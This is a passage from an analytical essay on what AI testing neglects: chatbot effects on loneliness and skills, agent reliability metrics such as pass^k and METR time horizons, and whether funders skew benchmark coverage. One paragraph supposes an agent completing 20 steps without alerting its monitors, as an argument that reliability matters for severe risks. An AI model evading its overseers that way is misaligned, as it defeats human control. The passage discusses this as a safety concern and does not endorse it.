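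Reporting on sensitive content held up better, and the interviews suggest a commercial reason. Business customers worry about their reputation, and a chatbot that insults a shopper can make the news the same day, whereas one that ranks women's job applications slightly lower may go unnoticed for years.

Difficulty explains some of the gaps. Reuel and colleagues say that privacy and labour conditions lack reliable measurement methods, and one interviewee said that designing new ones takes an extremely long time. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because several developers had already shown that they could do it. The researchers reasonably conclude that companies' incentives changed, though ten interviews are too few to establish how common each motive is. Companies may also keep energy figures secret because a competitor could use them to estimate how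 much compute a model needed.

Reuel and colleagues' study excludes effects on people and society, including effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model after release. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven subjects without following any users over time.

### Trials that follow users

Researchers usually learn how a product affects people by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which version. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial had nine groups, each combining one way of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal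 or free choice).

The March 2025 version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported that people who used the chatbot by voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, except among heavy users. A revised version reported no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse in every condition.

That last result is hard to interpret because people weren't randomly assigned how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or both. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* describes a survey, repeated at four-month intervals, in which loneliness predicted later chatbot use and chatbot use predicted later loneliness. A repeated survey is cheaper than a trial and can run longer, but something else in people's lives could be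 driving both loneliness and chatbot use.

The MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, have registered a 28-day trial with such a comparison group. Some participants will have daily personal conversations with an AI system while others carry on as usual.

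The choice of comparison can change the apparent result. In a two-week study at the University of British Columbia, 296 new students each texted a stranger, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only texting another person reduced loneliness. A company that compared its chatbot with a journal and asked only about mood could truthfully advertise a benefit.

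A larger trial found effects that a short test can miss. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

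In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Yet people who had the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and increasingly so over the month. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. Tests before release usually have to rely on first impressions. A developer that relied on them here would have chosen a friendlier chatbot and overestimated how much people would keep liking it.

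### Taking AI away

In some countries, most people have already used a chatbot, so a trial that introduces one may come too late to show what regular use does. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that instead paid regular ChatGPT users to stop. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. According to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), a browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices.

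Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. For someone of average loneliness, this is like moving from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. That group also met more people in person, although 84.4% of all participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. The break had no significant effect on their emotional state or how long they worked.

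The result is interesting but fragile. Dolan notes that the researchers designed the study to detect an effect three times as large and departed from their registered analysis, though the original method gave similar estimates. If a break had no effect, a difference this big would turn up about 3% of the time.

Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 of the 625 participants responded at that point, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. Everyone in the study had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded many people who depend on it for their jobs.

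### Measuring lost skills

Loneliness has standard questionnaires, but researchers are still working out how to measure lost skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a definition that compares people's decisions without help in two situations:

skilling effect = quality of unaided decisions after repeated use of AI − quality of unaided decisions if the same people had never used it

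A negative number means that people have lost skill. Nobody can observe the same doctor both with and without a year of AI assistance, so researchers need a comparison group of similar doctors who worked without it for the whole year. They also have to take the assistance away from the doctors who had it in order to test them, and a hospital may refuse this if the assistance helps patients.

The best-known evidence from real work falls short of this standard. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. But the study had only 19 doctors, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections. The patients in the two periods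 differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both probably would have if the doctors had become less skilled.

Experiments can provide a proper comparison group, but they usually cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. Those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes did better at first. Once they lost the help, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This is good evidence of a short-term effect. Over a year, the effect could build up, or people could learn when to work without help.

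A test that ends while people still have AI would measure only the benefit. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that lost skills and addiction are overlooked risks, describes a trial in which almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group consultants attempted data-science tasks. Those with AI performed better. That result would please an employer, but it doesn't show what the consultants could later do alone.

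### Why long studies are expensive

The payments in the Stanford-led trial give an idea of what a longer trial would cost. Participants could earn $80 for avoiding AI in the two-week group or $5.71 in the other group, plus up to $22.25 for answering surveys. These payments total at most about $40,000. Paying 306 people at the same weekly rate to avoid AI for a year would cost about $636,000, excluding survey payments and researchers' salaries. The actual cost would probably be higher, because $40 a week may not persuade many people to give up AI for a year.

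One cheaper design is to encourage a randomly chosen group to use AI more or less, without forbidding anything, as Fréget and colleagues plan to do with daily conversations. But if few people follow the encouragement, the study needs many more participants to detect the same effect.

Effects on jobs and power are harder to measure because no amount of funding can provide a clean comparison group. Suppose law firms in a city stop hiring trainees because AI can draft contracts. This hurts applicants who have never used AI as much as those who use it daily, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm. Researchers could compare cities or industries instead, but these differ in many other ways. The concentration of power in a few AI companies might affect whole countries at once, leaving no unaffected group within them to compare.

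Developers also replace models faster than long studies can finish. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A three-year study of schoolchildren would probably outlast several generations of the chatbot it examined. A developer may then dismiss a bad result as a problem with an old product.

Kirk and colleagues found a partial solution. They used Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, so no company could alter it during the trial. They also studied a property, friendliness, that later models share. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were getting friendlier, and that a typical 2025 model was moderately friendly on the trial's scale. The results may therefore apply to products that didn't exist when the researchers designed the experiment, provided that friendliness affects people in the same way in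 each.

### Usage records and who controls them

AI companies already have long records of what millions of people do with their products. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI automatically analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues had to ask their participants to share usage records, and 326 of the 442 who answered the final survey agreed.

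Anthropic's Economic Index is a regular series on how people use its Claude models. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) took conversations from November 2025, removed identifying details and asked Claude how complex each task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal life. The next edition covered February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*.

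A series like this can show, for example, that accountants are handing over longer tasks than they did six months ago, but not whether their firms have stopped hiring. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, so it added a survey, launched in April, that asks people how AI is changing their work and opportunities. But a translator who lost her clients to AI and never used Claude would be hard to reach through a survey of Claude's users.

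Anthropic decides which conversations to sample, how to classify them and what to publish. Its own model does the classifying, so an error in Claude's judgment of whether Claude succeeded would affect the results directly. The June edition sampled conversations more often and added a new classifier. Such changes can improve an edition while making it harder to compare with earlier ones. The series is still valuable, but if Anthropic lost interest in it, nobody else could continue it.

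### Who pays for research on society

Developers and governments paid for much of the research on chatbot users by having their own staff work on it. Four of the 11 researchers on the MIT trial worked at OpenAI, and several of the researchers who ran the British trial worked at the AI Security Institute. Developers also fund some of their critics. Sanmi Koyejo, who advised the study of release reports, lists support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, as well as NSF and the MacArthur Foundation.

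Britain has a dedicated programme for research on "systemic" AI safety, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it offered up to £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first pot was £4 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, with grants of up to £200,000 each, so they account for at most £4 million of the £8.5 million.

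The projects range from AI in court decisions to disinformation during emergencies. One strand, on workers, includes research on how automation affects operators' skills, which counts here as a long-run effect. But the only two project titles that mention evaluation are about the behaviour of AI agents. The projects last 12 months, including time to hire staff and recruit participants, so none can follow people for several years on this funding alone.

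Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. The coalition's shared fund has distributed only a small part of that sum. In May 2026, the fund announced $8 million in grants and a further $10 million for an open call that summer, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

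Nine organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a programme that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The grants support policy research, journalism, advocacy and guidance for colleges. None of the nine stated purposes includes a trial, a survey or a test. Some recipients may well measure AI's effects as part of their work, and the open call could attract proposals to do so. But even a funder that cares about society can fund little measurement. A foundation that wants to protect workers, for example, may reasonably prefer a campaign this year to research results in 2030.

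Safety philanthropy has spent little on these questions so far. Open Philanthropy closed its call on real-world impacts after awarding $2 million in grants. Anthropic's offer for research on users' wellbeing is the best suited to a long trial of the programmes described here. One of its larger grants, at $1.5 million, could pay 306 people to avoid AI for a year, whereas a British grant would run out within months. But a study of the same size on lost jobs or the power of AI companies would need a different funder.

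## Everyday reliability

Everyday reliability ought to be easier to measure than a chatbot's effects on people over a year, because a tester can have an AI system repeat one ordinary task a thousand times over a weekend. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including false statements and the work of checking for them, was the most common concern about AI. Yet agent benchmarks typically report one average score from a single run.

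### What a system can do and what it does each time

Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent is consistent if the same request under the same conditions gets the same result every time. It is robust to rewording if "cancel my flight and refund me" and "I can't travel, please return my money" lead to the same refund. It also needs to detect when it is likely to be wrong, so that it can pass the case to a human.

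That last ability has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which cases to check.

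Yao, Shinn and colleagues worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Their *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of consistency that other researchers have since adopted. In the test, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules while using its database. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the one correct state. The simulated customer's wording varies between runs, so repeated runs also partly measure robustness to rewording.

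Coding researchers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits code, because a program can throw away the attempts that fail their tests. An airline can't issue eight refunds and keep the best one. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then:

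pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Success rate on one run | At least one success in 8 runs | Success in all 8 runs | Success in all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99% | 90% |

At their best, these four agents look nearly identical, but only the last would be much use for unattended work.

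The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it on an average score can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of τ-bench's retail runs. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would succeed in all eight runs only about 2% of the time. It actually did so about 25% of the time, because it nearly always succeeded on some tasks and nearly always failed on others. This pattern is easier to manage than random failure, since a shop can have its staff handle the tasks the model nearly always fails.

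### The price of showing that failures are rare

Suppose the airline wants to be 95% confident that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing about 3,000 runs without a failure (0.999ⁿ = 0.05), so the airline needs about 3,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000.

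The cost of this testing depends on the task. At 10 cents a run, 3,000 runs cost $300. An agent's attempt at one paper in OpenAI's PaperBench costs roughly $400, and 3,000 runs at that price would cost $1.2 million, not counting grading. Running costs are therefore a good explanation for the lack of strict reliability tests on long agent tasks, but not for the lack of them on short chatbot questions.

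Marking is a problem even for cheap tasks, because the answer key has to be more accurate than the system being tested. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 runs. Real benchmarks can have far higher error rates. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Repeated runs also produce a less attractive score. Running GPT-4o eight times on τ-bench's retail tasks would have cost a company eight times as much and lowered the score from 61% to 25%.

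### Time horizons at two success levels

METR publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon, at two success rates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs the agent on it six times. METR fits a curve to the results to predict the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both are measured in the human's working time, not the agent's. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

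For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five.

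Even 80% is a low standard for everyday work, since an assistant that botched one task in five would need constant checking. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance, and that nobody has shown what happens at 95% or 99%. METR expects the trend at higher levels to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but failures at 99% may have different causes, such as an unusual file or a misread date, and these could be slower to disappear.

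METR gives practical reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times harder to measure. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Even the existing estimates are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail.

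A horizon also gives little information about whether an agent will repeat a success. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Another agent with the same horizon could be unpredictable on every task.

### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 corrected tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant must browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds.

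Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 955 attempts, with randomness reduced where the settings allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tests with five rewordings of each instruction, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changes to details such as date formats. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was. They also used a language model to look for harmful mistakes, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

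Agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions much less evenly. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task.

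The study combines consistency, robustness and predictability into one score and finds that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. This is partly due to its formula for consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, and one that improves from 10% to 50% success drops from 0.64 to 0. The same agent's pass^8 score, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts, would rise slightly. The study is good evidence that current agents are erratic, but weaker evidence that they have barely become more useful to someone who needs repeated success.

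Five runs also can't distinguish a fairly reliable agent from an excellent one, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. The researchers acknowledge other limits, including their use of only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They add that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe this will happen, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Nobody yet has the data to settle whether they are right.

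### Why demand produces few public tests

Buyers who want reliability may still not create public tests of it, because they can test privately or buy private evaluations from commercial ranking services. A bank cares about its own rules and customers, so a public test of airline refunds is of limited use to it. An airline that handles 3,000 refund requests a day can use one day's requests to test for a failure rate of one in 1,000, although somebody still has to notice the failures.

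There is little direct evidence that buyers test this way. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build internal evaluations from their own data, which suggests that they don't think every company already does. An anonymous reader commented beneath the essay that retailers usually discover inconsistent answers only after launch, because their trials measure whether the agent completes the task. One comment proves little, but private testing could have the same gap as public testing. Sierra published τ-bench, which also shows that a company with customers to satisfy doesn't always keep such tests to itself.

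Developers have little to gain from publishing how often their models fail. If one company counted only the tasks its model completed in all eight runs, while its rivals counted tasks completed in one, its model would look worse even if it were better. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and a higher score measured against a lower standard is easier to advertise.

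But developers sometimes publish unflattering figures. OpenAI and Google have released success rates for tasks their own researchers gave to AI systems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from these rates that success falls to 80% at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Both times are far below the three hours METR found for Mythos Preview, though the models and tasks differ, and real requests are messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

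These disclosures weaken the claim that developers hide their failures. They help customers less, because they cover research inside AI companies and don't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail.

Safety funders' priorities offer another explanation, since a funder worried about attackers who can keep trying has less reason to pay for tests of repeated success. METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and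 more open-ended tasks, whereas a 99% horizon would need very short ones.

This explanation is only partial. METR already runs each task several times and publishes the 80% horizon, and its stated objections to a 99% horizon are about cost and accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues thank supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several Princeton programmes, and they received free computing credits from OpenAI and Google. It is unclear from the acknowledgement whether any funder asked for research on reliability, but researchers can evidently do such work with safety funding and developers' credits.

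People who fear severe risks also have reasons to care about consistency. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps without alerting the people who monitor it. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete all 20 only about 12% of the time, so testing the steps separately would make it look much more dangerous than it is. But a modest gain in reliability could quickly make it dangerous, because at 99% per step it would complete all 20 about 82% of the time.

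### New reliability tests

Public testing of reliability is less sparse than it was in 2024. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports pass^k on both τ-bench and τ-trait, which varies how the simulated customers behave and adds telecoms and telehealth. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts a successor to τ-bench to low-resource Southeast Asian languages. It divides the rate of repeated success by the rate on a single run, so a score of 1 means an agent can repeat whatever it can do once. GPT-4o's original τ-bench retail results would score about 0.4 over eight runs.

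Other researchers are developing more general methods. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring consistent success on tasks of different lengths. The Princeton team publishes its results on an interactive dashboard and plans a regular reliability index. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* also presents the findings in response to a request for information on agent security, so the work may reach people who write rules as well as those who build models.

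Much of this work still relies on simulated customer service. Three of these projects use τ-bench or tests derived from it, and a school choosing a tutoring chatbot would learn little from how well an agent changes flight bookings. But unlike testing in law or Wolof, testing reliability doesn't always require a new benchmark, because anyone can rerun an existing one and report how often the results agree. Eight runs of AfroBench on a commercial model, for example, would cost about $20,000 at the price its creators paid, and would show whether a model that answers correctly in Yoruba is likely to do so again.

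## Whether funding causes the skew, and whether the skew is a mistake

One cyberattack benchmark received a grant about 170 times as large as the cost of those eight AfroBench runs. It is tempting to conclude that funders' tastes have distorted AI testing. That complaint has four premises:

1. Testing covers some subjects much more heavily than others.
2. The people who pay for tests care most about those same subjects.
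3. Their priorities cause the uneven coverage.
4. The result is worse than some alternative that was within reach.

Someone could accept the first two claims but reject the third, that funding causes the skew, because funders and test builders may both be responding to something else. Even if funders did cause the skew, they may have been right to do so.

### Uneven tests and uneven priorities

The evidence for uneven coverage is strong for agent benchmarks, where computing accounts for nearly half of the matches between tasks and occupations. For severe risks, the evidence depends on which collection of tests is examined. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from familiar benchmarks by risk and found none on whether AI systems might collude or fail to coordinate with one another, but developers' system cards report many other tests of severe risks.

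Office work has more tests than the best-known benchmarks suggest. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) started from about 66,000 papers accepted at leading conferences between 2023 and 2026 and found 434 benchmark papers that it classes as organisational. It separately gathered 522 prominent benchmarks, meaning those that industry trackers list, researchers recognise or leading developers report. Part of the gap may therefore come from which tests get attention, and funders can influence that without paying to build the tests.

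Testers also use some benchmarks far more than others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares academic benchmarks with three "economic" ones: OpenAI's GDPval, a terminal test and a banking test. Of the 421 model configurations with enough scores to include, 409 had results on nine benchmarks that are more widely used, but only 103 had results on all three economic benchmarks.

Funders' priorities only partly match this pattern. Developers want better coding, but Open Philanthropy asked in its 2023 call for tests of professions with many workers and still funded mostly tests of computing. Anthropic's 2024 invitation also covered languages and effects on society.

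These mismatches matter because inferring a funder's priorities from the tests it paid for would be circular. If every coding grant counts as proof that the funder wanted coding tests, priorities will always seem to match coverage. Calls for proposals, contracts and safety commitments are better evidence because they show what a funder wanted before anyone built the test.

### Rival explanations

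Every test needs money, so in one sense funding is a cause of all of them. It is more useful to ask whether coverage would differ if funders had wanted other things and everything else had stayed the same. At least four explanations other than funders' priorities could account for much of the skew.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Funders' priorities decide | Coverage changes when priorities change, even if the subject is no easier or harder to test |
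| Verifiable tasks are easier to build | Tests cluster where a program can mark the answer, whoever pays |
| Researchers test what they know | Money for unfamiliar subjects attracts few good proposals |
| Funders follow abilities that have already appeared | Models or tests show promise first, and grants come later |
| Private tests are invisible | Companies test more subjects than they publish |

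Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that tasks get tested more when they are easier to check, because the pattern of testing follows neither employment nor wages. But they didn't measure how easy each occupation's work is to check, so their evidence is mostly that two other explanations fit badly. Funders' priorities could also produce this pattern.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A funder may prefer coding tests because a program can mark them, in which case convenience influences what the funder chooses. Private tests that outsiders can't see would mean that the skew is smaller than it looks, but they wouldn't explain a skew in testing.

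### Four cases that separate them

Developers reported much less about their environmental impact in 2025 than in 2022, although measuring electricity use had become no harder. A change in what companies wanted to publish explains this better than verifiability or researchers' expertise does. This is evidence about publication more than measurement, since a company that stops reporting its energy use still knows the figure from its electricity bills.

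African languages gained tests as donors and researchers organised around them, while Quechuan and Oceanic languages still have hardly any. How easily answers can be checked doesn't explain the difference well, because marking an answer in Quechua is probably about as hard as marking one in Wolof. Donor money explains it better, but so does the existence of Masakhane, whose members already wanted to work on African languages. For AfroBench, the researchers probably chose the subject and the funders made the work possible.

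The coding benchmark SWE-bench came out before Open Philanthropy announced its call for proposals or gave the team a grant. We would expect that order if funders follow promising work. The team could still have hoped for recognition or jobs from AI developers, and the timing of the grant isn't evidence either way.

Another grant from the same call probably did change what got tested, because it likely helped pay for TheAgentCompany, a test of office work. In Wang and colleagues' data, TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks cover 30.4% of the occupational categories, while the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench cover 13.0%.

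Office work offers the best support for the explanation that benchmarks favor tasks whose results are easy to verify. Management is highly digital and highly paid, so agent benchmarks would cover it heavily if money alone determined what gets tested, but they barely cover it. A program can't check whether a manager's plan is sensible the way it can check whether code runs.

Open Philanthropy offered to pay for human markers but made few grants for measuring office work, so the cost of marking isn't the only obstacle. The applicants' expertise may better explain why there were so few.

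More recently, funders have produced tests of office work, even though it is hard to mark. OpenAI built GDPval, and the data vendor Mercor built APEX-Agents. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests knowledge work using business cases. One of its researchers had support from the US standards agency NIST, a programme funded by Accenture, and a research gift from Tata Consultancy Services. Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services sell consulting to businesses, so they have an obvious interest in the subject. Ease of marking is a good explanation of where agent testing began, but funders' priorities help to explain why it later spread to office work.

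Four cases can't establish how much each cause contributes. A stronger study would link many benchmarks to their funders and subjects, then check whether coverage changed after funders changed their priorities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that part of this is feasible. It extracts funders' names from papers at ten leading AI conferences and from the papers they cite, and counts 45,893 of 114,090 AI papers (about 40%) as funded. The data cover AI research in general, so someone would still have to identify the benchmarks and label what each one tests. Papers without a recorded funder would also be a problem, because a company that pays its own staff to build a test may have no grant to acknowledge.

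### A model of how companies could capture a benchmark

In the absence of such data, economists can at least work out when someone would have a reason to influence a test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present a model in which companies try to change a benchmark in their own favour. Each question j has a weight ω, which sets how much it counts. Company i can change the weights through lobbying, payment or other effort:

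new weight = old weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here ℓ is the company's effort, λ is how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design, and a indicates whether the question suits the company's strengths. The company then receives

payoff = R(s) − C − κ(ℓ)

where R(s) is the reward for its score s, C is the cost of improving its model or tuning it to the benchmark, and κ(ℓ) is the cost of its influence. Proposition 5 in the paper states that when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, companies have an incentive to push benchmarks towards their own strengths. The incentive grows with the stakes and with λ.

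As an illustration, suppose a benchmark gives coding and law a weight of 0.5 each. Company A scores 80 on coding and 40 on law, for an average of 60. Company B scores 60 and 70, for an average of 65. Now suppose λ is 0.1, A makes 5 units of effort to promote coding, and *a* is 1 for coding and 0 for law. The weight on coding rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 1, twice the weight on law. A's average rises to 66.7 and B's falls to 63.3, although neither model has changed.

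If each extra point is worth $100,000 to A, its gain of 6.7 points is worth about $667,000, so A would pay $300,000 to influence the benchmark. At $40,000 a point, the gain would be worth only $267,000 and A would not pay. Even at $100,000 a point, A would not pay if λ were 0.02, because the same effort would then raise its score by only 1.8 points.

The example treats a score as a weighted average, but Esposito and Zhang don't. In their model, a score equals the system's true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random error divided by the benchmark's validity. The weights affect only validity, which is how well the questions distinguish between leading models. Changing the weights can therefore make a score more or less noisy, but nothing in the equations makes it raise the company's expected score. The proof of Proposition 5 assumes a link between the weights and the expected score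 without deriving it. Treating a score as a weighted average would easily fill this gap, and the conclusion is plausible, but the mathematics supports it less than it seems to.

The same incentive applies when a company chooses the questions instead of weighting them. In the example, dropping law would give A a score of 80 and B 60. Choosing questions is closer to how funders decide what to test, but the formal model contains no funders. One could treat a developer's payment for a benchmark as influence. A safety charity has no AI model to promote and receives no reward for a high score, so Proposition 5 doesn't explain its choices.

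Another part of the paper may better explain why some tests don't get built. A builder who pays for a benchmark receives only a fraction, α, of the benchmark's value to society. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and is worth $1 million to society. A builder who expects to capture 30% of that value will build it, but one who expects 10% won't. If α is higher for coding than for Wolof, coding will get more tests even if nobody tries to make a model look good. Esposito and Zhang list whether α differs between fields as an open question.

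Their data concern what experts earn, so they don't show who influences benchmarks or why. Among more than 1,000 professionals on the platform of the data vendor micro1, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that difficult questions are expensive to write.

### A simulation that includes funders

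The October 2026 simulation by Dave and colleagues does include funders, in a market with six AI developers, one evaluator, the media, a regulator and 51 groups of consumers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. Money and scores affect each other in a loop:

1. The evaluator publishes each developer's scores.
2. Consumers choose a developer, partly by its scores and partly by their own experience, and the media report on the results.
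3. Funders look at the market and decide which developers to support.
4. Each developer adds this money to its revenue and spends part of it on research.
5. The research improves its model, which can raise its scores the next month.

The formula for a developer's research priorities gives 80% of the weight to the abilities the developer believes benchmarks reward, and 20% to what it thinks consumers need. Money has diminishing returns, so a developer with four times the budget improves about twice as fast, other things being equal.

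The simulation has four kinds of funder. In the version that runs on fixed rules, venture capitalists favour developers with a growing market share, good press and few accidents, but avoid those that already dominate. Corporate investors favour a large market share, good press and few accidents. Governments and foundations use the same formula, which rewards growth in market share and few accidents. None of these formulas includes a benchmark score, so scores influence funders only indirectly, through consumers and the media. In another version, language models play the funders and see the scores directly. The foundation's instructions describe it as often supporting "underdogs and public-good capabilities".

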